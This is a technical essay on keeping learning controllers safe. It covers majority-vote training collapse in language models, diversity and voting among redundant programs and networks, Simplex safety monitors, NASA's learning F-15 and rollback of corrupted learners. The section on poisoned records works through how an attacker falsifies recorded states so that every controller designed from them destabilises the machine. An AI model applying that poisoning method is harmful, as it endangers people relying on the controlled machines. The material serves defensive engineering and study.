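Training that rewards the majority answer makes shared errors worse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the loop: a wrong answer wins the vote, training makes it more likely, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. Suppose a wrong answer starts with 60% of the votes, the correct answer has the rest, and each update multiplies the wrong answer's odds by 1.5. After four updates, agreement has risen from 60% to 88% and accuracy has fallen from 40% to 12%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a proposition that, under this reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not it is correct.

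*From the Inside Out* (2026) measured the effect on a model of about 7 billion parameters training on competition mathematics. The share of votes for the winning answer rose much faster than in training with the true answers, but accuracy did not keep up and levelled off after about 125 steps.

The method still often works. Wang and colleagues applied its standard form to five language models and six sets of questions. Accuracy improved in 23 of the 30 combinations and fell in four, in the worst case from 39.5% to 10.9%. In the other three, training collapsed before the end. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also reports that such training can improve a model at first and then collapse. Training on the majority answer is useful when the model is usually right, but no one can tell from the votes alone whether it is.

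Wang and colleagues' method makes smaller updates when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 cases. However, it addresses only chance variation, because they think the bias generally cannot be identified without outside information. Several of the remedies listed in *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) add a further check, such as using tools to verify answers before the vote.

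These results apply only partly to controllers. A drone can measure how far it has drifted off its path, whereas the language models in these experiments receive no such feedback. The risk of reinforcing a shared error is greatest when a controller's instances train to imitate the voted command, because this also rewards agreement. Any controller faces the same risk when the sensor that measures its error is wrong.

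### Poisoned records

*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on controllers that an engineer designs directly from records of a test run. The attacker changes the recorded states of the machine but not the recorded commands, and does not need to know the machine's physics or the engineer's design method.

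A machine with a single state shows how the attack works. Suppose its position error develops as

next error = 1.1 × error + command

The attacker adds twice the current error to each recorded next error, so the records show a factor of 3.1 instead of 1.1. According to these records, the command −3.1 × error would remove the whole error in one step. On the real machine, the factor becomes 1.1 − 3.1 = −2, so the error doubles and changes sign at every step. An error of 1 centimetre grows to more than 10 metres in ten steps.

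A more cautious design does not help. Any controller of this type that is stable according to the records multiplies the recorded error by a factor between −1 and 1. The real factor is lower by 2, so it lies between −3 and −1, and the error always grows. Digge and colleagues prove the corresponding result for machines with many states and linear controllers, and confirm it in simulations with and without measurement noise. They also show how to falsify the records while keeping the appearance of one continuous run. Three instances with different controllers of this kind would therefore all destabilise the machine if they relied on the same records.

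The engineer in this study designs the controller once, before operation. An online learner could discover the mistake from new records, but perhaps not in time. At 50 commands per second, the ten steps in the example take 0.2 seconds, while Pan and colleagues' drone needs up to 5 seconds to adapt to a new disturbance.

An attacker could also falsify the new records that an online learner trains on. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) studies secure control despite poisoned records, but it assumes that measurements during operation, which an online learner uses for training, are free of attacks. It leaves combined attacks to future work.

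## Whether differently built learners fail independently

The standard remedy for shared errors is diversity, which means making the instances different on purpose. Three controllers that learned from the same poisoned records will fail together, but one that learned from different records might not fail with them. However, experiments since the 1980s have mostly found that separately built programs and networks fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

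### What can differ between instances

Engineers can make learners differ at several levels, and each level removes different causes of error.

| Difference | Shared error it could remove | Shared error it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | A poor policy that one unlucky training run happened to reach | Anything wrong with the data, sensors, reward or method |
| Training data | A gap or poisoned records in one data set | Conditions that none of the data sets cover |
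| Architecture | A weakness of one network design, such as too few units to represent strong winds | Misleading data and rewards |
| Learning algorithm | A flaw in one learning rule, such as steps that overshoot | Misleading data and rewards |
| Sensors | A bias or blockage in one kind of sensor | A badly chosen reward |
| Objective | An omission in one reward, such as motor temperature | False readings and records |

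A second speed sensor of the same make, on the same axle, may well develop the same bias, whereas a satellite receiver measures speed differently. Separate data sets protect against poisoning only if the attacker can't reach two of them. Different objectives are the hardest to use, because instances with different rewards will disagree even when all are working correctly, and the voter cannot distinguish this from a fault.

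### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers first tried diversity on ordinary software, in a method called N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs.

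Six of the programs never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. A vote among three versions failed on about 40 in a million on average, a reduction by a factor of about 18. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on fewer than two in a million. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level for this problem and concluded that engineers should use the method with care.

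### The dispute over the experiment

The result started a long argument with Algirdas Avižienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them nearly five years later in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics blamed casual programming and a short acceptance test, arguing that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs and that the 200 tests only checked whether a program was fit to take part. In simulated use, the students' programs averaged 1.6 faults each, compared with 1.8 in the UCLA experiment that the critics preferred.

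The critics also pointed out that identical faults were rare in the UCLA programs. But a voter compares outputs, and Knight and Leveson had found that faults in unrelated parts of two programs could make both fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson could find no statistical test of independence in the UCLA papers.

Another complaint, from one critic, was that the method should not be counted as failing when two of three programs are wrong in different ways, because the voter then finds no majority and issues no wrong output. Knight and Leveson answered that a system has failed if it produces no output when it needs one, which is clearly true of a drone in flight.

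The best evidence for Knight and Leveson is a NASA-led repetition in which one of their critics took part. It tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs, and its results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently. The benefit of voting in that experiment is less certain. The table in Knight and Leveson's reply implies that a vote among three programs cut failures by a factor of 30, while Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, gives a factor of 4.

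The critics were right to raise program quality. Bishop puts the Knight and Leveson programs at around 3 faults per thousand lines of code. Programs from a later flight-control experiment, which had stricter rules for specification and testing, contained about 0.5 after a first round of acceptance tests and 0.05 after a second. Better programs share fewer faults because they contain fewer. Even so, after the first round, voting among three of the flight-control programs cut failures by a factor of about 13, no better than in the Knight and Leveson experiment. The factor rose to about 58 when the voter also corrected errors inside the programs.

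Many of the shared faults in these early experiments came from the specification. In one experiment, three teams wrote programs to shut down a nuclear reactor. The specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. A learner's reward and training data have a similar role because they define what the learner should do. A test based on the same reward cannot expose a mistake in that reward.

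### Why independent teams fail on the same inputs

Two programs can fail together even if their programmers worked separately and made no mistake in common. As Bishop summarises it, Eckhardt and Lee argued in 1985 that failures will coincide if mistakes are more likely on some inputs than on others.

Suppose a drone flies in calm air 98% of the time and in sudden gusts 2% of the time. Three teams, working in isolation, each build a learner. Each learner has a 0.2% chance of issuing a bad command in calm air and a 40% chance in gusts. Within each condition, the learners fail independently.

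| Condition | Share of inputs | One learner fails | At least two of three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm air | 98% | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| Gusts | 2% | 40% | 35% |
| Overall | 100% | 1.0% | 0.7% |

An engineer who knew only the overall failure rate of 1% and assumed independence would expect the vote to fail on 0.03% of inputs, but it fails on 0.7%, over 20 times as many. The vote works very well in calm air but hardly helps in gusts, where nearly all the failures occur.

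The same reasoning works for any number of conditions. Let θ be the probability that a newly built learner fails on a particular input. The chance that two such learners both fail is the average of θ², and

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is how often the learners would fail together if they failed independently. The variance can't be negative, so learners built in the same way fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input is equally hard.

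Littlewood later refined the argument by allowing for different methods of development. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose one method produces learners that struggle in gusts and another produces learners that struggle in dim light. If each condition covers 2% of inputs and the failure rates are the same as above, the two learners fail together on about 0.4 inputs in 10,000. They would fail together on 1 if their failures were independent, and on 32 if they were built by the same method. The theoretical case for diversity therefore depends on using methods whose learners struggle with different inputs, and isolating the teams does nothing to ensure that.

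Bishop describes inputs that were hard for every version. In the NASA experiment, each program had to identify and exclude faulty sensors. Two versions had quite different faults in the code for this task, but both were likely to fail when a sensor's status changed, so they failed in the same bursts. A learning controller would face the same difficulty when a sensor breaks, which is when the vote matters most.

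Some programs also hide errors until a common condition reveals them. If an output is true whenever any of several conditions is true, an error in one condition has no effect while another is true. When the others become false, errors in all the versions can affect the output at once. The missile program contains many such steps, and Bishop considers it something of a worst case. Similarly, a thrust limit in control software can hide three different errors as long as every learner's command exceeds the maximum.

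### How strongly the errors of neural networks coincide

Independently trained networks show the same pattern. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or objects in small photographs. They varied the training data, the architecture and the method of choosing random starting parameters, and repeated each combination ten times. They measured the correlation between the two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both networks fail on exactly the same images.

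| What differed | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Only chance during training | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Training data | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Data, architecture and starting method | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Only changing the training data made a clear difference. The second architecture had just one more layer than the first, so a bigger design change might have had a larger effect.

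A correlation of 0.6 leaves little of the benefit of redundancy. If two networks each fail with probability p, both fail with probability

ρp(1 − p) + p²

where ρ is the correlation. For p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.6, this is about 60 failures in 10,000, compared with 1 for independent networks and 100 for a single network.

Lower correlation also doesn't guarantee fewer joint failures. The networks with separate data made more varied mistakes, but they were less accurate, at about 90% on letters instead of 91%, and 66% on photographs instead of 72%. With these figures, the formula gives a joint error rate of about 6.5% on letters whether or not the networks shared their data. On photographs, the rate rises from 22% with shared data to 26% with separate data.

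High confidence did not protect against shared errors either. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the letters into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were about them. In the most confident groups, the correlation between the networks' errors was practically 1, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other nearly always was too. Mislabelled images may explain some of these cases. In the most uncertain group, the correlation fell to 0.45 with the same data and to about 0.27 with separate data.

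They then trained two networks together with a penalty for repeating each other's mistakes. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation to around 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy on letters by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. An extreme penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

Different views of the same object helped most. Five networks each learned to recognise three-dimensional digits from a different angle, roughly imitating separate sensors, and their average correlation was about 0.24. The networks were right 75% of the time on average, and at least three of the five were right 82% of the time. Equally accurate but independent networks would have reached 90%, so the group achieved about half of the possible gain. For five networks that saw identical letters, accuracy rose only from 91% to 92%, when independence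 would have allowed more than 99%. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests spending money on different sensors before different architectures.

Gottschalk and colleagues asked whether redundancy could make it practical to prove that a self-driving car sees better than a human driver. By their most optimistic estimate, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion labelled images. Testing two independent systems would need only 52 million, but a correlation of just 0.01 between them, far lower than any the researchers expect in practice, raises that to 37 billion. An engineer would also have to prove that the correlation is low enough, which takes about as much data as the direct test.

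### Voting among unequal networks

When instances differ in design, they usually differ in quality too, and a simple majority vote can then do worse than the best member. Gao and colleagues trained three well-known image networks on the same traffic-sign data and tested them on half of a set of 12,630 images. The best network was right on 98.13% of images and the majority vote on 97.88%. Adding the networks' probabilities, with more weight for the safer networks, raised accuracy to 98.40%. It also reduced dangerous errors, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80, from the best network's 17 to 11.

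Gao and colleagues also altered the images slightly to deceive the networks. Under the stronger of two kinds of attack, all three networks lost more than 40 percentage points of accuracy, falling to between 47% and 57%. The weighted vote reached 62%, about 5 points above the best network and 15 above the weakest, which the researchers use as their baseline. The vote made 48 dangerous errors, compared with 118 for the network that made the fewest, so a weighted vote can apparently prevent many of the worst mistakes even when it cannot restore accuracy.

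### Programs written by AI

Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive, which kept N-version programming rare. AI systems now write them cheaply, and two studies from 2026 repeat the old experiments on such programs. The programs neither learn nor control a machine, so the results are evidence about diversity in design but provide little direct evidence about learning controllers.

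In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's missile specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of these never failed in a million further tests. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed together, compared with the 115 inputs expected if the programs failed independently.

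Most of the joint failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, although one with a radius of 5 encloses them all. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several of the coding tools.

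Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68% of all possible trios never failed. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. However, one very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the average would have been about 173. No trio failed more than 419 times, and the average of 131 is almost exactly what would result if 31% of trios failed on the same 419 inputs. Voting apparently removed nearly all individual failures but left the shared ones.

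Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader test with 12 language models, 224 programming problems, five programming languages and three wordings of the request. They kept only programs that passed three basic tests. A vote among three raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 90%, and a vote among five raised it to 91%. These gains were 43 to 44% of what independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24 to 27% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the wording hardly helped at all.

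The pair of models with the least similar failures achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs, so choosing the models carefully helps. But no combination beat the best single model, which was right 98% of the time. Failures also coincided more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows. Nogueira and colleagues examined the faulty programs by hand and found that different symptoms often had the same cause. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of these patterns came from the same wrong approach, so judging diversity by the variety of symptoms would have overestimated it.

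### The case for diverse modules

Partial independence can still be worth paying for. The vote in Knight and Leveson's experiment fell far short of what the theory predicted, but a company whose vehicles failed 40 times instead of 700 would consider the money well spent. Diversity also protects against faults that would defeat a whole set of identical replicas, such as a bug in one training program. And an engineer often doesn't know in advance which instance will turn out best, particularly if all of them keep learning, so comparing the vote with the best instance somewhat understates the vote's value.

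deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose such a system for AI in general. Several AI modules receive the same input, and a protocol for Byzantine agreement decides which output to act on. To tolerate one module that behaves arbitrarily, they use four, following the 3f + 1 rule, and require three to agree. They recommend different architectures, training data, hardware and suppliers, so that one flaw does not affect every module. They cite the Space Shuttle as a precedent, with four redundant computers and an independent fifth as a backup.

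The paper argues for the design without testing it. Its guarantee holds as long as no more than f modules are faulty, and the protocol does nothing to keep the number of faulty modules that low. In one of its examples, four of a car's five modules recognise a plastic bag on the road, one mistakes it for a person and votes to brake, and the car rightly drives on. If the object were a person who looked like a bag, the votes could be the same and the car would hit the person. Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that several modules are most likely to be wrong together on unusual objects like this.

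deVadoss and Artzt also suggest training one architecture from different starting parameters, and they describe the errors of such networks as independent. The Wuppertal results contradict this. Networks that differed only by chance had error correlations above 0.7.

If a module's state changes over time, as a learner's does, their proposal also calls for the protocol to include agreement on each update. Like robust averaging, such agreement works only for learners with matching parameters, so diverse learners can vote on their actions but not on their updates.

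### Learners that share one stream of data

Of the differences Gottschalk and colleagues tried on identical images, separate training data lowered the correlation most, but that separation is hard to maintain when the instances keep learning in operation. Suppose an engineer trains three instances on separate data sets and installs them in one drone. All three then learn from the same flights. If each keeps its most recent 200,000 records and the drone adds 50 per second, the last of the separate data is gone after 67 minutes. The parameters may preserve some of the original differences for longer, but the new data does not reinforce them.

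Learners on one stream can come to behave differently, as the game players of Ostrovski and colleagues and the image networks of Summers and Dinneen did, but they can still share many of their errors. Suppose each of Summers and Dinneen's networks was right on about 90% of the images. If their errors had been independent, exactly one of any two networks would have been wrong on 18% of the images, so the two would have disagreed on at least that many. They disagreed on only 10.6%, so both must have been wrong on at least 4.7%, compared with 1% under independence.

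Other learners stayed more alike, including Summers and Dinneen's linear models and some of Lin and colleagues' learners, which shared part of their network. None of these experiments measured how error correlation changes over months of operation, and the Wuppertal networks learned only once, before testing. It would be unwise to assume that the diversity measured before a controller is installed will last in service.

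An engineer can check whether the instances are losing their diversity by periodically running a copy of each on a fixed set of recorded situations with known correct responses. If the copies increasingly fail on the same situations, diversity is falling, even if the voter still records plenty of disagreement. The check covers only the recorded situations, and the engineer must keep them out of the training data.

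Each instance could also reserve part of its memory for its own original data, or train on only some of the new records. Both methods slow adaptation to current conditions, and instances that differ more may also learn less from actions that the others chose. Dividing the records also doesn't help when all of them lack the same conditions. If the drone has spent an hour in calm air, none of the three instances will get records of gusts from that hour.

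## Safety monitors, rollback and what certification accepts

Learners that train on the same flights can all learn the same harmful behavior, and voting then fails to filter it out. A safety monitor compares the machine's speed, attitude or position with limits that engineers fixed before operation, so a dangerous command can trigger it even if every learner produced that command.

### The Simplex architecture

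The usual way to build such a monitor is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first developed for testing new controllers on safety-critical machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine but has no safety guarantee. A safe controller is simple enough to analyse and may do no more than stop the machine. The monitor selects which of the two is in control. An online learner can serve as the high-performance controller.

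In each control period, the learner proposes a command, and the monitor checks whether the machine's state lies in a region from which the safe controller can recover it. If so, the learner's command goes to the motors. Otherwise, the safe controller takes over until the machine is well inside the region again.

Engineers calculate this region for the safe controller alone, so the region stays valid however often the learner changes its parameters. Nobody has to verify a network that keeps changing, which is the main attraction of Simplex for online learning.

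Nesti et al. (2026) built such a system for an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright. The monitor combines two angles and their rates of change into one number, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region. A simplified version with one angle shows why a single number is useful. Let the index be

(tilt / 20°)² + (tilt rate / 100° per second)²

A tilt of 16° and a rate of 70° per second are both below their separate limits, but together they give 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13, so the safe controller has to act. On the real pendulum, the safe controller took over when this sum reached 1 and handed back control only when it fell below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching.

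Calculating the index took less than half a microsecond. The neural network's output took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds to arrive, including communication, the slowest just within the control period of 4 milliseconds. The monitor also checks that a fresh command has arrived, so the pendulum does not depend on the network meeting every deadline.

The guarantee has two weak points. First, a single bad command could carry the machine out of the region before the next check, so the monitor should test the predicted next state instead of the present one. Nesti et al. left this out because time was short and their region was conservative, and they did not see the problem in their experiments. Second, the calculated region might include states from which the safe controller cannot recover. They looked for such states in simulation, varying the pendulum model's parameters by 5%, and found none,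 though they note that sampling gives no absolute guarantee. They also propose the design for training on the physical machine, but the pendulum results do not cover this use because the network had finished training before the tests.

### A monitor that reads the same sensor

Simplex protects the car with the slowly failing speed sensor only if the monitor has another source of speed data. A monitor with a limit of 27 metres per second that reads the faulty sensor would receive a steady 25 while the car speeds up to 27.8, so it would never act. The safe controller would not help either, because it would hold the same false reading at 25. The pendulum has this weakness too, since the network, the monitor and the safe controller all depend on the same two angle sensors.

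With a satellite receiver, the monitor hands control to the safe controller once the car's true speed passes 27. This happens after about 74 minutes, when the sensor reads 7.4% low. The safe controller must also use the receiver. If the monitor compared the two instruments directly and raised an alarm at a difference of 3%, it would detect the fault sooner, after about 30 minutes.

The comparison cannot identify the faulty instrument. A car can use the higher reading and slow down, which is nearly always safe. Neither reading is a safe default for an aircraft, because flying too slowly can make it stall and flying too fast can damage it.

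### NASA's learning F-15

NASA's modified F-15B combined conventional redundancy with a single network that learned in flight. The programme aimed to keep a damaged aircraft controllable without giving the controller information about what had broken. Engineers simulated damage either by freezing one stabilator, a movable tail surface that controls both pitch and roll, or by altering the response of the canards, the small surfaces ahead of the wing, to make the aircraft less stable.

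*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes a flight control system with four redundant channels and no mechanical backup. Each channel had two processors for the ordinary control laws and redundancy management, and a third for the experimental control laws. The neural network ran on a single, separate computer.

Larson, Burken and colleagues explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that the project used a single computer because it kept the hardware and software simpler, although the lack of redundancy added risk. They judged this approach cost-effective and safe because any problem with the network would return the aircraft to its conventional control laws.

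The small network multiplied a handful of inputs by adjustable weights and added the result to the commands of a conventional controller. Every 12.5 milliseconds, a learning rule changed the weights in proportion to the difference between the aircraft's actual and intended response. A damping term and fixed limits kept the weights from growing too large. The rule also had a dead zone, meaning it ignored errors below a threshold, so that the network did not keep adapting to trivial errors.

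#### The floating limiter

The worst failure Larson and colleagues considered was a hardover, in which the network suddenly drives a control surface far in one direction and keeps it there. Their first monitor disconnected the network when acceleration or another flight quantity exceeded a fixed limit. In a simulated pitch hardover, it acted at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the sideways acceleration never reached the limit, so the monitor didn't act.

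They therefore added a monitor that checks the network's commands before the aircraft responds. This floating limiter places a window around the current command and lets the window move only slowly. If the window reaches 10 units to either side, a command that alternates quickly between −8 and +8 passes unchanged, but one that jumps to 50 stops at 10 and can then rise only as fast as the window moves. When a command presses against the edge, the limiter stops the network's learning. If the command stays there for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the conventional control laws take over.

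With the floating limiter, the simulated pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g. In a test with a canard failure, the limiter reduced the peak from 11 g to about 2.5 g. Without the limiter, the predicted load on the forward fuselage in that test exceeded 200% of its design limit.

Larson and colleagues checked each planned manoeuvre by simulating a hardover at half-second intervals, which meant 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre. The limiter needed different settings for undamaged flight, for the first three seconds after a failure, and for the time after that. A tight setting protects well in normal flight but would disconnect the network just when the network had to make large corrections, as happened in a few simulations.

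The team wanted to monitor the structural loads directly, but the model that predicted them needed more memory than the flight computers had and, according to Bomben and colleagues, was not accurate enough. Instead, they restricted the flights to conditions in which the predicted loads left a wide margin.

#### What happened in flight

The clearest benefit appeared when the engineers made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* uses the stability margin as its measure, which is how far the control loop can change before the aircraft becomes unstable. The first margin in the table is how much the feedback can weaken, converted here from decibels. The phase margin is how much delay the loop can tolerate, expressed as an angle.

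| Simulated failure (canard setting) | Permissible fall, no learning | Permissible fall, learning | Phase margin, no learning | Phase margin, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (mild) | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.5 (severe) | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |

Learning made a large difference after a severe failure but little after a mild one. After the severe failure, the weights kept changing as a test pilot repeated a manoeuvre, moving the stick back and forth at increasing speed, until one weight reached its limit. The aircraft then followed its intended response more closely, but the stronger feedback reduced the stability margin at high frequencies and could eventually have excited vibrations in the structure. The learning rule received no measurement of that margin, so nothing in it counteracted this trend until oscillations began.

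Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report that learning brought no consistent improvement when two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft with a frozen stabilator. With the stabilator frozen 2 degrees from its normal position, one pilot noticed a quicker response and less unwanted roll, and the measured reduction in roll was about 30%. The other pilot ran into the roll oscillations mentioned in the first section, so he rated precise sideways control 7 with learning, compared with 3 without it, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

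Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillations to one weight in the pitch network. This weight had adapted to cancel unwanted pitching, which distorted the aircraft's roll response. A larger value for one weight in the roll network would have corrected this, but the dead zone filtered out every roll error that could have trained it. The engineers had set the dead zones 20% above the errors they saw in moderately aggressive simulated flight without a failure. A smaller dead zone would let the network respond to such oscillations but would also make it more sensitive to small errors.

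The floating limiter was a poor defence against oscillation. It is designed to limit commands that persist in one direction, so it allows rapid movement back and forth.

The pilots were learning too, which makes the ratings hard to interpret. On his first attempt with a frozen stabilator and no network, one pilot rated the two parts of the formation task 6 and 5. On a later flight with the same failure, he rated both parts 3. The programme offers good evidence that a network can learn in a crewed aircraft with suitable limits in place, but much weaker evidence about how much it helps a pilot after damage.

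One flight also ended early because a control channel really failed. The aircraft had three other channels but only one neural network. This arrangement makes sense for an experiment because the monitors and conventional control laws are fixed programs, so ordinary redundancy suits them, and the aircraft could still fly without the network.

### Learning from the safe controller

In the F-15, a monitor could stop the network from learning but could not teach it. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) uses the safe controller as a teacher. The learner, called the student, has trained in a simulator and continues to train on the real machine. The teacher is based on a physical model and runs in parallel with the student, so its command is always ready.

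When the machine comes close to the edge of its safe region, the teacher takes over for a fixed number of steps and brings the machine well back from the edge. The student stores the teacher's commands in its training memory in place of its own unsafe ones, so it trains on commands that the machine carried out, as an outvoted replica must.

The number of steps the teacher needs follows from a proof by Cao and colleagues that its distance measure falls to at most β times its previous value at every step. If β is 0.8 and the measure has to fall to a tenth of its starting value, the teacher needs at most 11 steps, because 0.8¹⁰ is 0.107 and 0.8¹¹ is 0.086. The proof assumes that the difference between the teacher's model and the real machine stays within a known bound, so it does not cover a change that breaks this bound, such as a broken leg on a walking robot.

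The first tests used a simulated cart that balances a pole, with more friction than the student had met in training. The students tested had only two to five episodes of further learning, and their policies were still poor. In the tests shown, the system never left its safe region with the teacher, but it did with the original policy and with a student that had learned without a teacher.

The second test used a real four-legged robot. The student had learned to walk at 0.6 metres per second in a simulator and had to walk at 0.35 metres per second on the robot. Cao and colleagues report that the robot stayed within its limits from the first 15-second episode. They switched the teacher off in the 20th episode, after about five minutes of walking, and the student continued to walk safely. The student also learned faster and more steadily with the teacher than without it.

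These experiments are closer to the conditions of a vehicle in service than most voting experiments, because a real machine learned while it moved. However, they included no processor or sensor faults. A false sensor reading would mislead both the student and the teacher, and the student would then store the teacher's mistaken corrections as good examples.

### Letting the monitor use learned information

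A cautious monitor can make a machine almost useless. An earlier design for self-driving cars, Perception Simplex, checks for obstacles with a laser scanner and a geometric method whose range engineers can prove. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the method. With illustrative values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, the car is certain to detect an obstacle 0.6 metres high from 50 metres away. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, it can stop in that distance from 28 metres per second, or somewhat less once reaction time is included. The engineer can therefore calculate a safe maximum speed. But the only thing this monitor can do about a missed obstacle is stop the car completely.

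*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the learned driving system and the safety layer exchange information. If the driving system proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer returns the limits that the action would break and requests a new proposal. The new proposal might steer the car round an obstacle. If the second proposal also fails the check, the safety layer applies its own safe action.

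They prove that this procedure always selects a safe action under three assumptions. Every action that passes the check must really be safe, the safety layer must always have a safe action available that leaves the car in a state where another safe action exists, and the safety layer must operate under the conditions for which engineers verified it. The proof is short because most of the conclusion follows directly from these assumptions. It doesn't depend on how the learned system arrives at its proposals, so it would still hold if the parameters changed during the journey. A faulty laser scanner would violate the assumptions.

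The safety layer may also use a neural network's outputs, such as the positions of lane markings, which let it disregard an obstacle outside the lane. Bansal and colleagues write that certification standards prohibit the use of such unverifiable outputs in a safety layer, and they derive conditions under which it should be acceptable. One such case is when the output comes from a function independent of the one the safety layer guards, meaning that neither function uses the other's results. In their example, lane detection and obstacle detection meet this condition, although both use the same sensor data. Dirt on the sensor could still disturb both, so an engineer has to show more than independence between the programs.

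### Rolling back a learner

After a monitor takes control from a learner, the learner still has its harmful parameters. Rollback replaces them with parameters saved earlier. If only one replica is corrupt, copying a healthy one is better because it keeps what the healthy replica has learned since the last save. Rollback is for when all replicas have learned the same wrong thing or the healthy ones no longer form a majority.

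A saved copy is useful only if it is older than the corruption. For a bit flip that causes an immediate failure, the most recent copy is usually old enough. A slow error can corrupt every saved copy before the monitor acts. Suppose the car saves its learner every 10 minutes and keeps the last five copies. When the monitor acts after 74 minutes, the oldest copy dates from minute 30, when the sensor already read 3% low, so all five copies contain some of the false compensation for drag.

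Spacing the copies unevenly solves this without requiring more of them. Five copies that are roughly 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 minutes old reach back to before the sensor began to drift. They take up about 16 megabytes for a learner with the parameters and optimiser averages of the Zurich example. The engineer should protect them from the learner's processor, which could otherwise overwrite them after a fault.

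Choosing the right copy requires evidence from outside the learner. The reward-based trigger that the federated learners used would not work here, because the speed reading stays at 25 and the reward looks normal. The car could compare each saved model's predictions with speeds from the satellite receiver and restore the newest model whose predictions match. It also has to delete or correct the false records in the training memory, or the restored learner will make the same mistake again.

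Rollback restores the controller's parameters but not the machine's physical state. A car may still be travelling at 27 metres per second, or a drone may be tilted and falling, when the old policy is restored. The safe controller therefore has to stabilise the machine before the old policy takes over. The old policy may also be out of date, for instance if the drone has picked up a payload since the parameters were saved.

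An engineer can also restart a learner from a clean copy at regular intervals, whether or not anyone has found a fault. This practice, called rejuvenation, limits how long a hidden corruption can survive. Suppose each of three replicas suffers a hidden fault once in 100 hours on average. After ten hours without repair, the probability that at least two are corrupt is about 2.5%. If all three restart every hour, this probability never exceeds about 0.03%.

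The calculation assumes that the faults are independent and the copy is clean. Restarting an online learner also discards everything it has learned since the copy was made. The hypervisor in the pendulum system, which keeps the network's software separate from the safety software, can shut down a malfunctioning part and restore a trusted backup, which suits a network that has finished training. A drone controller that lost what it had learned about the wind every hour would need several seconds to adapt again each time, and a recent backup might already contain the corruption. Restarting the replicas one at a time avoids losing all three at once, but each then has to catch up, as a repaired replica does.

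### What each protection catches

| Fault | Voting and comparing replicas | Fixed monitor and safe controller |
|---|---|---|
| One replica issues a wrong command | Masked within the same control period | Acts only if the machine nears its limits |
| One replica has a wrong parameter that matters only in strong wind | Comparing hashes finds it in calm air | Misses it until the wind rises |
| A hardware fault makes one training update slightly wrong | An exact vote on gradients finds it | Misses it |
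| All replicas have learned a dangerous response | Misses it | Acts if the machine leaves the safe region |
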